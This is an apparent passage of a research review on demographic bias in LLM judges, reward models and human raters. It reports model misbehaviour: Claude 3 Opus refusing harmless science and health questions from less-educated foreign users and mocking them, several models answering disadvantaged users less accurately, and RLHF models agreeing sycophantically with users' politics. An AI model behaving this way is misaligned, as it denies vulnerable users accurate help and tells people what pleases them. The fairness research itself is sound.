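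*LLM-as-a-Demographic* extends the test to 23 open-weight models and more than 43,000 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text is. Most studies compare average ratings, but an average can hide disagreement within a group. This one compares how the judge and the group spread their ratings over a five-point scale:

s = 1 − ( |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄| ) / 4

P₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the lowest rating, P₂ is the probability it assigns to the two lowest ratings combined, and so on. The Q values are the corresponding shares of the group's actual ratings. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means one is entirely at the lowest rating and the other entirely at the highest.

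In one example, four women rated a Reddit comment that attacked male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it "not offensive at all", one chose the middle rating and one found it "very offensive", so the Q values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. With a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and nearly all the rest on the next rating, which gives P values of 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1. The differences add up to 1.30, so s is about 0.67. Without a profile, s is 0.64. The profile brought the judge's ratings slightly closer to the women's, but the judge represented the women as almost unanimous when they disagreed. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites other evaluations in which models with demographic personas made groups look more uniform than they are.

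Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated people best. In the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, as LLM judges must, adding a profile brought the ratings closer to those of White people, men, and people with a high school or college education. It moved them further from those of women, Black and Asian people, and people with graduate degrees. No age group showed a clear effect.

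The largest losses were on offensiveness, where s fell by 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 equals moving about 30% of the judge's probability one step in the wrong direction. Larger models were no better at using a profile. Base models, which lack the extra training, improved for every group, though their ratings were less accurate to begin with.

### Stereotype or general push

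The researchers conclude that a profile moves the judge "toward a stereotype, not toward the group". But part of that shift could be unrelated to the particular group, if adding any profile raises or lowers the ratings. Subtracting one profile's shift from another's cancels any effect they share. The table does this with the published averages for instruction-tuned judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive number means the first group in the comparison gives higher ratings.

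| Rating | Groups compared | Real difference | Difference in the judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black vs White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Asian vs White | +0.015 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Women vs men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black vs White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian vs White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | Women vs men | −0.004 | −0.011 |
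| Intimacy | Black vs White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Asian vs White | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy | Women vs men | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The strongest evidence of a stereotype is that the judges treated women as more easily offended than men, even though women and men gave almost the same offensiveness ratings. The judges also exaggerated the difference between Black and White people's offensiveness ratings by about half.

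The judges did come close to the real difference between Black and White people on intimacy, and between Asian and White people on politeness. The researchers count the Asian politeness result as an error, because the Asian profile raised the judges' ratings although Asian people gave lower ratings than average. But the White profile raised the judges' ratings even more, so the difference between the two groups was about right.

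The fourth premise is therefore partly correct. Judges change some ratings when they receive a group label, and some changes match familiar stereotypes. But some changes are accurate, some seem to come from having any profile at all, and some go in the wrong direction without matching an obvious stereotype. The averages also can't show why a judge changed a particular rating.

Adding a person's actual views to the profile may not prevent the problem. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models received a persona with both a demographic trait and a position to express. The models sometimes replaced that position with an attitude stereotypical of the group. A judge given a profile that lists both "woman" and "likes detailed figures" might similarly replace the stated preference with a stereotype of women.

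*LLM-as-a-Demographic* used tweets, emails and Reddit comments, not advice from an AI. A judge that treats women as more easily offended might not assume that they would rather skip the arithmetic. But the offensiveness result shows that a judge can rate as if men and women differ when they barely do, so a judge might choose answer B for a woman even if women don't prefer it.

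## How people judge help and feedback when they know whom it is for

Reward models are trained on people's preferences, so if people favour answers that fit a stereotype, a reward model can learn to do the same. Psychologists were studying related behaviour long before chatbots, in experiments about nurses, teachers and politicians. Many of these experiments test whether people talk differently to members of a group, but graders don't write the answers they score. The experiments most like grading are those in which participants see someone helping a member of a group and then rate the help.

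### Rating patronizing talk to older people

In *Evaluative Perceptions of Patronizing Speech Addressed to Elders* (Ryan, Bourhis and Knops, 1991), 186 adults read a conversation between a nurse and a 76-year-old nursing home resident. The nurse spoke either neutrally or in a patronizing way, and the resident came across as alert or forgetful. Readers rated the patronizing nurse as less respectful, nurturing, competent and benevolent than the neutral one, and thought the resident was more frustrated.

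Researchers now call this style elderspeak. According to *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026), its features include slow, high-pitched speech, short words and sentences, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you".

Raters don't seem to excuse elderspeak when the listener appears to need it. Ryan, Meredith and Shantz (1994), in *Evaluative Perceptions of Patronizing Speech Addressed to Institutionalized Elders*, found that the resident's alertness had no effect on how badly 256 adults viewed the patronizing style. Raters' own beliefs about older people didn't seem to matter either. Among the 188 observers in Balsis and Carpenter's (2005) *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, those who held stereotypes about age disliked elderspeak as much as those who didn't.

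However, the observers also judged the listener to be less able than someone who received ordinary speech. *Elderly respondents' perceptions of patronizing speech by service providers toward elderly adults* (La Tourette, 1999) found the same among raters living outside nursing homes. Someone grading AI answers could similarly take a simplified answer as a sign that the requester needed one. In Balsis and Carpenter's experiment, the observers rated the speaker poorly despite judging the listener to be less able.

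These studies included only older listeners, so they can't show whether raters would have disliked the same talk even more if the listener had been young. In the credit-card example, raters could mark down answer B, which leaves out the arithmetic, for everyone, but less for a woman of 61.

### The same script for a client of 28 or 69

In *Patronizing Young and Elderly Adults* (1993), Harwood, Giles and colleagues varied the age of the person being spoken to. They gave 222 students (average age 19) a short conversation between a dentist's receptionist and a client who arrives late. In the patronizing versions, the receptionist doesn't listen properly, acts like a parent and suggests that the client got mixed up about the time. The client either goes along with this or objects ("no, the bus just didn't come on time"). Either the client was 28 and the receptionist 69, or the reverse. The wording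 was identical for both age pairings, except for how the client gave her name.

The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, combining both ages.

| Rating | Neutral | Patronizing, client goes along | Patronizing, client objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist is patronizing | 3.29 | 5.92 | 6.19 |
| Receptionist is nurturing | 5.59 | 2.93 | 2.47 |
| Receptionist's status | 5.38 | 4.22 | 3.64 |
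| Client is satisfied | 5.10 | 2.94 | 2.05 |

Harwood and colleagues expected the students to be more forgiving of patronizing talk when the client was old, which would make the gap between their ratings of neutral and patronizing talk smaller for the 69-year-old than for the 28-year-old. They found no such difference, and none of the results came close to statistical significance. The same comparison between gaps would reveal a grader's preference for stereotyped answers.

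This is the most relevant human evidence on age, but it has weaknesses. The receptionist's age changed along with the client's, so a harsher view of a young receptionist could have offset any leniency about talking down to an old client. With about 37 students per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. Harwood and colleagues point out that the script had about six patronizing remarks in a short passage, and that people might accept a milder version for an older client but not a younger one. This may apply to Answer B, which is much milder than anything the receptionist said.

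### When older people do the rating

In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 patients in a German hospital the same nursing scenes in neutral language and in elderspeak. The patients were 82 years old on average and had no serious cognitive impairment. Forty preferred the neutral version, one preferred elderspeak and four had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients gave the statement "I feel treated disrespectfully" an average of 1.2 for the neutral version and 4.0 for elderspeak. Some added that it depends on the relationship, and that a nurse they had known for a long time could call them "my dear".

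Some older people object less strongly to being patronized. Ryan, Kennaley and colleagues found that every group of raters thought less of a nurse who kept patronizing a resident, but nursing home residents were the most accepting. An annotator who rates answers on behalf of someone else may therefore be stricter than that person would be.

Ryan, Hamilton and See tested whether the caring tone of baby talk made up for its lack of respect. Both younger and older raters judged caregivers who used baby talk to be less respectful and less competent than caregivers who spoke neutrally, and no more nurturing.

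Elderspeak combines several changes, and García argues that some of them help. Shorter, simpler sentences can make instructions easier to follow, while exaggerated intonation does more to make people feel treated like children. Healthy older adults know more words than younger adults but process them more slowly, so García suggests that slower speech may suit them better than simpler words. A 61-year-old can read a written answer at their own pace, so there is little reason to simplify its vocabulary. But raters who dislike "sweetie" may still see nothing wrong with a polite answer that leaves out the numbers.

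### What people say and what they approve of

Elderspeak is common even though raters dislike it. García cites studies that found it in almost a quarter of utterances to older people and in two-thirds of nursing home conversations. Yet when Ryan, Maclean and Orange had 50 professional carers rate patronizing scripts, the carers disliked them much as 120 other adults did. These carers may not use elderspeak themselves, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume that people will rate answers highly for doing what they do themselves.

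That caution applies to *Self-presentation in interracial settings* (Dupree and Fiske, 2019), which studied whether White Americans present themselves as less competent to minority audiences. It first examined campaign speeches by White presidential candidates, 74 speeches over 25 years according to Big Think. Democrats used fewer words related to competence, such as status and skill, with minority audiences than with mostly White ones. The topics may have differed too, since a speech in a church calls for different words from a speech to business owners.

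Experiments can avoid that problem. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Respect and the white liberal* describes experiments by Dupree and Fiske in which White liberals addressing a Black person were more likely than conservatives to tone down their vocabulary, for instance by using "happy" instead of "euphoric". The difference was small but statistically significant. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the findings in 2019 with a reminder that social psychology has a replication crisis.

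The participants chose their own words. A person who picks "happy" for a Black listener may be trying to get along, and might have no preference between the two words when rating someone else's writing.

### Softer criticism of the same essay

In *Feedback to Minorities*, Harber (1998) had White undergraduates comment on an essay that they believed a Black or a White fellow student had written. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black, mainly in their comments on content rather than on mechanics such as grammar. Harber's explanation is that people worry about appearing prejudiced, and criticizing an argument can look like prejudice more easily than correcting a clear-cut error such as a misspelling.

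Harber's team later found the same tendency in teachers. Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* reports that teachers who thought a poor essay was by a Black or Latino student gave more praise and less criticism than those who thought the student was White.

Reeves, Pennebaker, Harber and colleagues (2019) also studied the wording of feedback in *The conflicted language of interracial feedback*. White students gave a Black writer more praise and encouragement to pursue a career in writing, but in simpler, less analytical language with more positive emotion words. Their comments resembled a mix of answers B and C in the credit-card example, with plainer language and more reassurance.

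The evidence for this bias is fairly consistent, though much of it comes from Harber's own group. In one database of replications, the 2019 study is the only successful repeat listed for *The positive feedback bias as a response to self-image threat* (Harber, Stafford and Kennedy, 2010). Croft and Schmader (2012) found independent support in Canada, where students praised Indigenous and White writers about equally but criticized the Indigenous writers less. The bias also seems to depend on the situation. *Constructive feedback in cross-race interactions* predicted that it would weaken when people felt accountable for the quality of their comments, and the results generally supported this.

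In all these experiments, participants gave help to the student. Annotators usually send their ratings to a developer, so they have less reason to worry about hurting or offending the requester.

Nishen and Kessels (2022), in *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays*, tested whether teachers comment differently when they expect the pupil to read their comments. They had 132 German trainee teachers assess two weak essays, one under a Turkish name and one under a German name. Half the trainees believed they were emailing their comments to the pupils, and half knew that only the researchers would see them. Comments to pupils were much warmer and included almost five suggestions per essay, while comments to the researchers included almost none.

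The Turkish-named pupil received slightly higher grades (6.7 compared with 6.4 out of 15) and higher ratings for content, but not for style and mechanics. Contrary to what Nishen and Kessels expected, this advantage was no larger when the pupil would see the comments. Earlier German studies had often found the opposite bias in assessments that pupils wouldn't see. For example, trainee teachers gave pupils with Turkish names worse grades despite finding the same number of errors.

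These results suggest that annotators could be biased even if the requester never learns their scores. But the trainees were judging a pupil's work, not advice written for the pupil. Someone who gives a Turkish-named pupil a higher grade might still think honest criticism would help that pupil more than vague praise.

### When "good" means good for that group

The trainees might also have meant that an essay was good for a pupil with a Turkish background. Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis proposed in 1994 that people often judge members of a group against what they expect from that group, and called this *shifting standards*. A research summary on Grantome, a grant database, gives the example that "good" verbal ability may mean something different for a woman than for a man.

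An invented example shows how this can hide a stereotype. Suppose a teacher expects essays from group P to be worth 40 points out of 100 and essays from group Q to be worth 60. The teacher rates each essay on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "about what I expected":

rating = 4 + (perceived quality − expected quality) / 10

The teacher thinks an essay from group P is worth 52 points and one from group Q is worth 58. The ratings are 4 + (52 − 40)/10 = 5.2 for P and 4 + (58 − 60)/10 = 3.8 for Q. The essay from group P gets the higher rating even though the teacher thinks it is worse.

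The teacher's preference for the essay from Q would show if the teacher were asked to score both essays out of 100, with points meaning the same for everyone, or to say which one deserves a prize. If the essays were equally good, the six-point difference would be a bias that did not show in the ratings.

*Race-based shifting standards of SES* (Weeks, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) replicated the effect in judgments of people's social and economic position. The effect only partly fits the German essay results, because the trainees showed no bias when rating style and mechanics, even though they used the same kind of subjective scale. Shifting standards can also be fair. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) notes that it is reasonable to judge the work of second graders and college students differently.

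This research concerns judgments of people and their work, but a similar shift could affect ratings of AI answers. An annotator might expect less from an explanation written for someone who left school at sixteen. If this raises the ratings of two answers equally, the difference between them stays the same, just as it does when a reward model's scores all shift by the same amount.

However, the top of the scale can prevent both scores from rising equally. Suppose the annotator gives A 6 out of 7 and B 3 when the requester has a degree, and is two points more generous when the requester left school early. B rises to 5, but A can rise only to 7, so the gap shrinks from three points to two. A lower standard can therefore make the ratings less sensitive to the missing arithmetic, even if the annotator doesn't think simpler answers are better for early school leavers.

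Annotators who compare answers A and B side by side avoid much of this problem, because they apply the same standard to both. But both answers are for the same requester, whereas the essays were by members of two groups. The comparison can therefore show which answer an annotator prefers for this requester, but not whether the annotator would accept a worse answer for this person than for someone else.

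### What this implies for preference data

The elderspeak studies suggest that annotators would mark down openly patronizing answers for older people, and probably wouldn't make much allowance for age. They don't show whether this holds for subtle simplification, written advice, or requesters of different nationalities or politics. The essay studies show that a writer's race and ethnic background can affect how people comment on their work, but they don't show which of two pieces of advice people would choose for that writer.

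Malaviya and colleagues and the ParaS2S team collected human ratings that give some further reason to think people like tailoring less than LLM judges do. However, neither set of ratings isolates the effect of telling an annotator only the requester's group.

A reward model that favours stereotyped answers may not have learned this from annotators who knowingly favoured such answers. Annotators who see only the conversation, like those for HelpSteer3, may not know the requester's group. The reward model could have learned the association from its base model's training text.

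The experiments by Harber and by Dupree and Fiske apply more directly to people who write example answers for a model to imitate than to graders. If a developer told these writers that the requester was Black, they might unintentionally write simpler and more flattering answers. The model could then learn that style, even if annotators would have rejected it when comparing answers.

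## Models that answer differently depending on who seems to ask

A grader can reward a stereotyped answer only if it is given one. If every draft for a requester who left school at sixteen omits the arithmetic, even a fair grader can't choose one that includes it. Most research on how models change their answers to suit the requester tests only the answering model. Two exceptions are a rater that OpenAI built to look for stereotypes and work on whether graders reward answers that agree with the requester.

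### The same exam questions from four people

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answer less accurately when the user seems less educated, speaks poor English or comes from outside the United States. They first posted the work in 2024, and the models date from early that year.

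Each prompt was a short first-person biography followed by a multiple-choice question. The instructions didn't mention the biography. The questions came from TruthfulQA (817), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and SciQ (1,000), a set of science exam questions. The right answer to an exam question is almost always the same whoever asks, so lower accuracy for one group is hard to defend as tailoring.

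GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. In them, Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect". Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei comes from a Russian village, had little schooling, speaks simple English and likes fishing.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than without a biography. For GPT-4 and Llama, the losses for less educated users were statistically significant only on questions designed to elicit a misconception. On SciQ, Claude did clearly worse for both of the less educated users. Llama's drop was significant only for the one with poor English, and GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance.

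### Low education and foreign origin together

Jimmy and Sharon differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote two pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and similar language, changing only the education level. One pair described a user from the US and the other a user from Iran. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
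|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On SciQ, low education reduced Claude's accuracy by 2.4 points for the American (94.1 − 91.7) and by 25.5 points for the Iranian (94.8 − 69.3). The two losses would be equal if the effects of education and nationality simply added up, so about 23 points of the Iranian's loss come from the combination of the two traits. On TruthfulQA, the combination accounts for about 9 points.

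The other models show no clear pattern across these four biographies. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama scored lower on SciQ with each biography than with none, and lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, but most of the biographies raised its score on TruthfulQA.

Another set of biographies described men and women from the US, Iran and China. On SciQ, Llama scored 89% to 91% for the highly educated users, slightly above its score without a biography, but only 74% to 77% for the less educated ones. GPT-4's score also fell for less educated users, from 96% to between 93% and 94%. Claude's accuracy also varied with gender, although only the name changed. For highly educated users, it averaged 79.5% on TruthfulQA for men and 77.4% for women.

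Claude also refused more often when the user was both less educated and foreign. It chose none of the options for 10.9% of these users' questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners, so neither trait alone made much difference. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

The appendix to the 2024 version gives examples. One is a SciQ question about which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When given no biography, Claude answered nuclear bombs. When given the biography of the less educated Russian, it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It also refused to tell him when ovulation usually occurs.

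Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. Their wording suggests these are percentages of refusals, not of all answers, although some of the condescending examples they print answer the question correctly.

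### Caricatures and role-play

One objection is that Jimmy and Alexei are caricatures. The researchers acknowledge that language models exaggerate when they describe people, which could inflate the results. They also used biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, and found no systematic difference between real and invented ones. But all the real biographies described highly educated people. GPT-4 wrote or adapted the less educated ones, so the check doesn't cover the group with the largest losses. The matched pairs are better evidence against this objection, because they keep the hobbies and the style of English nearly constant.

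Another problem in the published answers is that Claude sometimes speaks as if it were the user, rather than talking down to him. When Alexei, the less educated foreign user, asked how to beat inflation, Claude announced that it was speaking in broken English and replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another answer, it claimed to know more about Jimmy's interests, car repair and whittling, than about biology.

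Claude may have treated the biography as a role to play, since the prompt didn't say what it was for. Models can lose accuracy when they adopt a persona, so some of the wrong answers may come from imitating an uneducated man, and those would be poor evidence of how Claude treats an uneducated reader. Role-play can't explain every reply, because some address the user directly. In one, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Labelling the biography as a description of the person asking would help separate the effect of role-play from the effect of who is asking.

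Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human graders contributed to the problem. People who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and training on their ratings could teach a model to give such people less accurate answers. The researchers also suggest that training may encourage models to withhold answers to avoid misleading someone. They didn't test any graders. The first explanation requires that signs of low education in prompts go along with a preference for worse answers in the training data.

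### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. In *The Personalization Trap* (2026), the closest newer study of profiles, Fang, Xu and colleagues gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. Each question describes a situation and asks what the person in it is likely to feel. That person isn't the user, so the user's background shouldn't matter. Nine annotators also checked the 42 questions, and the researchers removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably vary between groups.

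The system prompt included the user's profile, as it might for an assistant with memory. Each of 30 profiles had an advantaged version, with money, connections and a helpful family background, and a disadvantaged one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
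| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, was more accurate for disadvantaged users. Most of Claude's drop in accuracy came from adding any profile. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, switching from an advantaged to a disadvantaged user lowered accuracy more than adding the advantaged profile did.

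These gaps are much smaller than the 25 points that Claude 3 Opus lost on SciQ, but the tests are too different to show that models have improved. The test has 33 questions, so one answer changes the score without a profile by 3 points. The profiles also combine many facts, so the results can't be attributed to education or any other single trait.

Fang and colleagues then varied age, gender, religion and ethnicity separately from wealth, and asked three models for advice on handling emotions. As with reward models, the direction of bias depended on the model. Judged against an expert ranking of the options, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice for women and non-binary users than for men, while Qwen3 4B chose better advice for them.

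In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) changed only the English of the requests and left out the biography. They started with real requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, such as to edit a text or write a story. A language model translated each one into English at different levels of skill in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. 34 open-weight models then answered a sample of 5,000 translated requests.

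More skilful requests tended to get better answers. Each extra level of skill, on a four-level scale, went with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale, depending on the feature. The difference between the lowest and highest levels would therefore be about 0.1 to 0.4 points for one feature. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.2 points higher.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But their answers tended to be less organized when the request was poorly organized, and to use a limited vocabulary when the request did. No one asked for this simplification, and someone who needs help with a job application in English probably wants the letter to be better than their own English.

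Some of the effect comes from the request itself, whoever seems to be asking, because "content" includes how fully the request develops its ideas, and a vague request gives any model less to work with. Among requests with similar meanings, those with better vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers, but those with better grammar got worse ones. The quality ratings also came from an LLM judge, whose scores correlated at 0.55 with those of two human annotators.

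The judge saw a clean translation of each request, so it rated the answer against what the person had meant to ask. This is a sensible way to keep the requester's English from biasing the grade. A judge that saw only the clumsy version might accept a plain, thin answer because it seems to suit the writer.

Refusals may be rare for everyday questions. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused none of the harmless requests for advice from users who differed in age, gender and immigrant status, but their tone varied between users, including how much they hedged. A grader comparing two answers would see these differences, which a developer counting only refusals would miss.

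### Stated identity, names and dialect

All these results depend on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares six cues. Four give a name or state an identity, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two are an earlier conversation written by a person and one written by a language model. The users differed in age, gender or race. Seven models gave more than 10 million responses to 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice.

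The researchers divided the questions into eight sets and tested each set for differences by age, gender and race, which made 24 tests for each type of cue about the user's identity. Answers differed significantly between groups in 1 of the 24 tests when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in 20 when it was an identity stated in the user's message, and in 9 when it was a real conversation. The researchers suggest that models treat "I am a woman" as a sign that the user wants an answer for women, even when gender has no bearing on the question. The statement may also carry more weight because it comes just before the question.

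The cue also changed which groups differed. Real conversations led to differences in nine cases, and another cue led to exactly the same differences in only two of them. On moral disputes from Reddit and on political writing, conversations often had one effect on the results for Black and White users, and stating the user's race had the opposite effect.

When users stated their age, the models followed some familiar assumptions, recommending salaries up to $5,000 higher for older groups and telling them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on the user's demographics, though age can be a good reason for medical caution in other cases. Neither difference appeared when the models had to infer age from a name or a conversation.

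In the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a biography in the user's message states the user's background outright, so it resembles the cue with the strongest effects. A model that knows only a name, or has seen a few earlier chats, may treat people much more alike. Graders that see a written profile are also told the requester's background outright.

Stating an identity can shift a model's answers in the opposite direction from implying it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open-weight models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, White or Singaporean. In others, he stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

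Stating an identity made refusals more common, and for Black users it also moved the answers further from the original Wikipedia text. Dialect reduced refusals to almost zero and brought the answers slightly closer to that text, but made answers on sensitive subjects more negative. Haq and Saldías think the models' safety training responds to explicit words such as "Black" but not to dialect.

The dialect prompts were short artificial instructions that began with phrases like "Yo, I'ma need some help", so they test how models react to conspicuous markers more than to the way people normally write. Only the prompts that stated an identity described the user as a sales executive. Even so, a developer who tested only stated identities would have concluded that these models are more cautious with Black users, and one who tested only dialect would have concluded the opposite.

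### Groups that the model guesses

Users may reveal their demographic group without meaning to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave three small open-weight models conversations in which a user asks for tips about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some of these were neutral, such as bread or watching films, and others were stereotypes from earlier research, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men. The conversations ran for six rounds after the user's introduction.

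To find out what a model had inferred about the user, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They added the words "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation and used the probe to predict the user's racial group at that point. After neutral conversations, the probe labelled Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 7.4% of the time. After conversations full of items stereotyped as Asian, it did so 98.8% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%.

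The models almost never stated these guesses outright. When the user asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. But when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The probe's added words invite the model to guess, so the probe may find an inference that the model wouldn't have made in an ordinary reply. The festival story is better evidence that a guess can affect what the user reads.

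Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When users who had introduced themselves as White talked about items linked to another race, the probe for Gemma predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. All three models made some wrong assumptions about the gender of users who had already stated it. Gemma also mentioned the wrong gender more often in its advice and stories, by 8 to 26 percentage points depending on the combination.

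A grader may still guess the requester's group after the demographic line is removed from the prompt. Asking the grader whether it considered the requester's race wouldn't reliably reveal such a guess, because a model can answer "no" even when the guess affects what it writes.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) found that the user's race changed what chatbots recommended, but the chatbots didn't acknowledge this when asked. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, the neighbourhoods and colleges recommended to Black users matched where Black people actually live and study less closely than those recommended to White users matched where White people do.

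Even a perfect match to those averages could ignore what a particular person cares about, such as rent, schools and the journey to work.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

The largest study of names, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if users with different names had sent them. It covered six models and 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. The names suggested a gender and one of four races, and reached the model through either ChatGPT's memory or a profile the user can fill in.

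GPT-4o's ratings of GPT-4o mini's answers showed no significant difference in quality by the requester's gender or race. The test would miss any fault that GPT-4o doesn't recognize.

Their main measure was the rate of harmful stereotypes. In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving a woman the childhood projects and a man the engineering ones might count as a harmful stereotype. But models vary their answers even when the name stays the same, so such a pair can arise by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

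net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reverse pairs

Suppose women get the childhood projects 40% of the time and men 10%. The stereotyped pair then appears in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of comparisons and the reverse pair in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, for a net rate of 30%. If both groups got the childhood projects half the time, each kind of pair would appear in 25% of comparisons, and the net rate would be zero.

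For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in every model across a random sample of English conversations. It was highest in open-ended tasks, especially stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Small changes in wording could alter the result for an individual prompt. In the "ece" example, the name affected which projects a user got, but the difference disappeared when "some" replaced "5".

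The low average is reassuring, but many ordinary requests, such as adding numbers or correcting a sentence, leave little room for a stereotype. The model also received the written profile with a warning that the information was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the name came from memory than when it came from the written profile. A developer who pastes in a profile without such a warning may see larger effects.

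The study also looked for small differences that are not necessarily harmful, and some of them resemble answer B in the credit-card example. GPT-4o compared replies to users with women's and men's names without knowing which was which, and chose the woman's reply as the one in simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Replies to women were also slightly more concise and included slightly fewer specific examples.

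These differences are too small for one user to notice, and people may not see them at all, since GPT-4o's ratings of which reply was simpler correlated at only 0.48 with people's ratings. The researchers call this part of their work a proof of concept. Still, a grader that even slightly favoured simpler answers for women would have slightly simpler answers to choose from.

### OpenAI's rater and the group labels

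While building their measure, Eloundou and colleagues initially told GPT-4o which reply had gone to which group and asked whether the difference was a harmful stereotype. It called nearly any difference harmful, even trivial ones. When they swapped the labels, it often called the same two replies a harmful stereotype the other way round, contradicting its first verdict.

Rewording the question didn't solve the problem, but hiding the labels reduced it. In the final version, the rater saw two replies and had to decide whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. To report a stereotype, it had to work out from the text alone which reply belonged to which group.

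This is direct evidence that knowing the requester's group can distort a language model's judgment, though here the distortion counted against tailored answers. The rater was told to look for stereotypes and found too many. A judge told to reward personalization might instead find too many good reasons for a difference. In both cases, the label could encourage the judge to connect a feature of the answer to the group, whether or not the group influenced it.

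With the labels hidden, the rater's judgments on gender correlated closely (0.86) with those of a varied group of people. The correlation was lower for race, at 0.75 when comparing replies to Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Raters based on Claude and Llama models were not much better overall. The finding of few racial stereotypes is therefore less certain than the finding on gender.

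Hiding the labels works here because the rater judges how two replies differ, not which reply is better for a particular person. A grader deciding whether advice about iron suits the person who asked needs to know whether that person is a woman.

### Agreement with the requester's politics

Models can also please users by agreeing with their political views, a form of what researchers call sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) was an early test that put biographies of liberal and conservative users before political questions. A model trained with RLHF could give opposite answers to the same question, each matching the user's politics. The researchers concluded that RLHF didn't remove this tendency and might encourage it.

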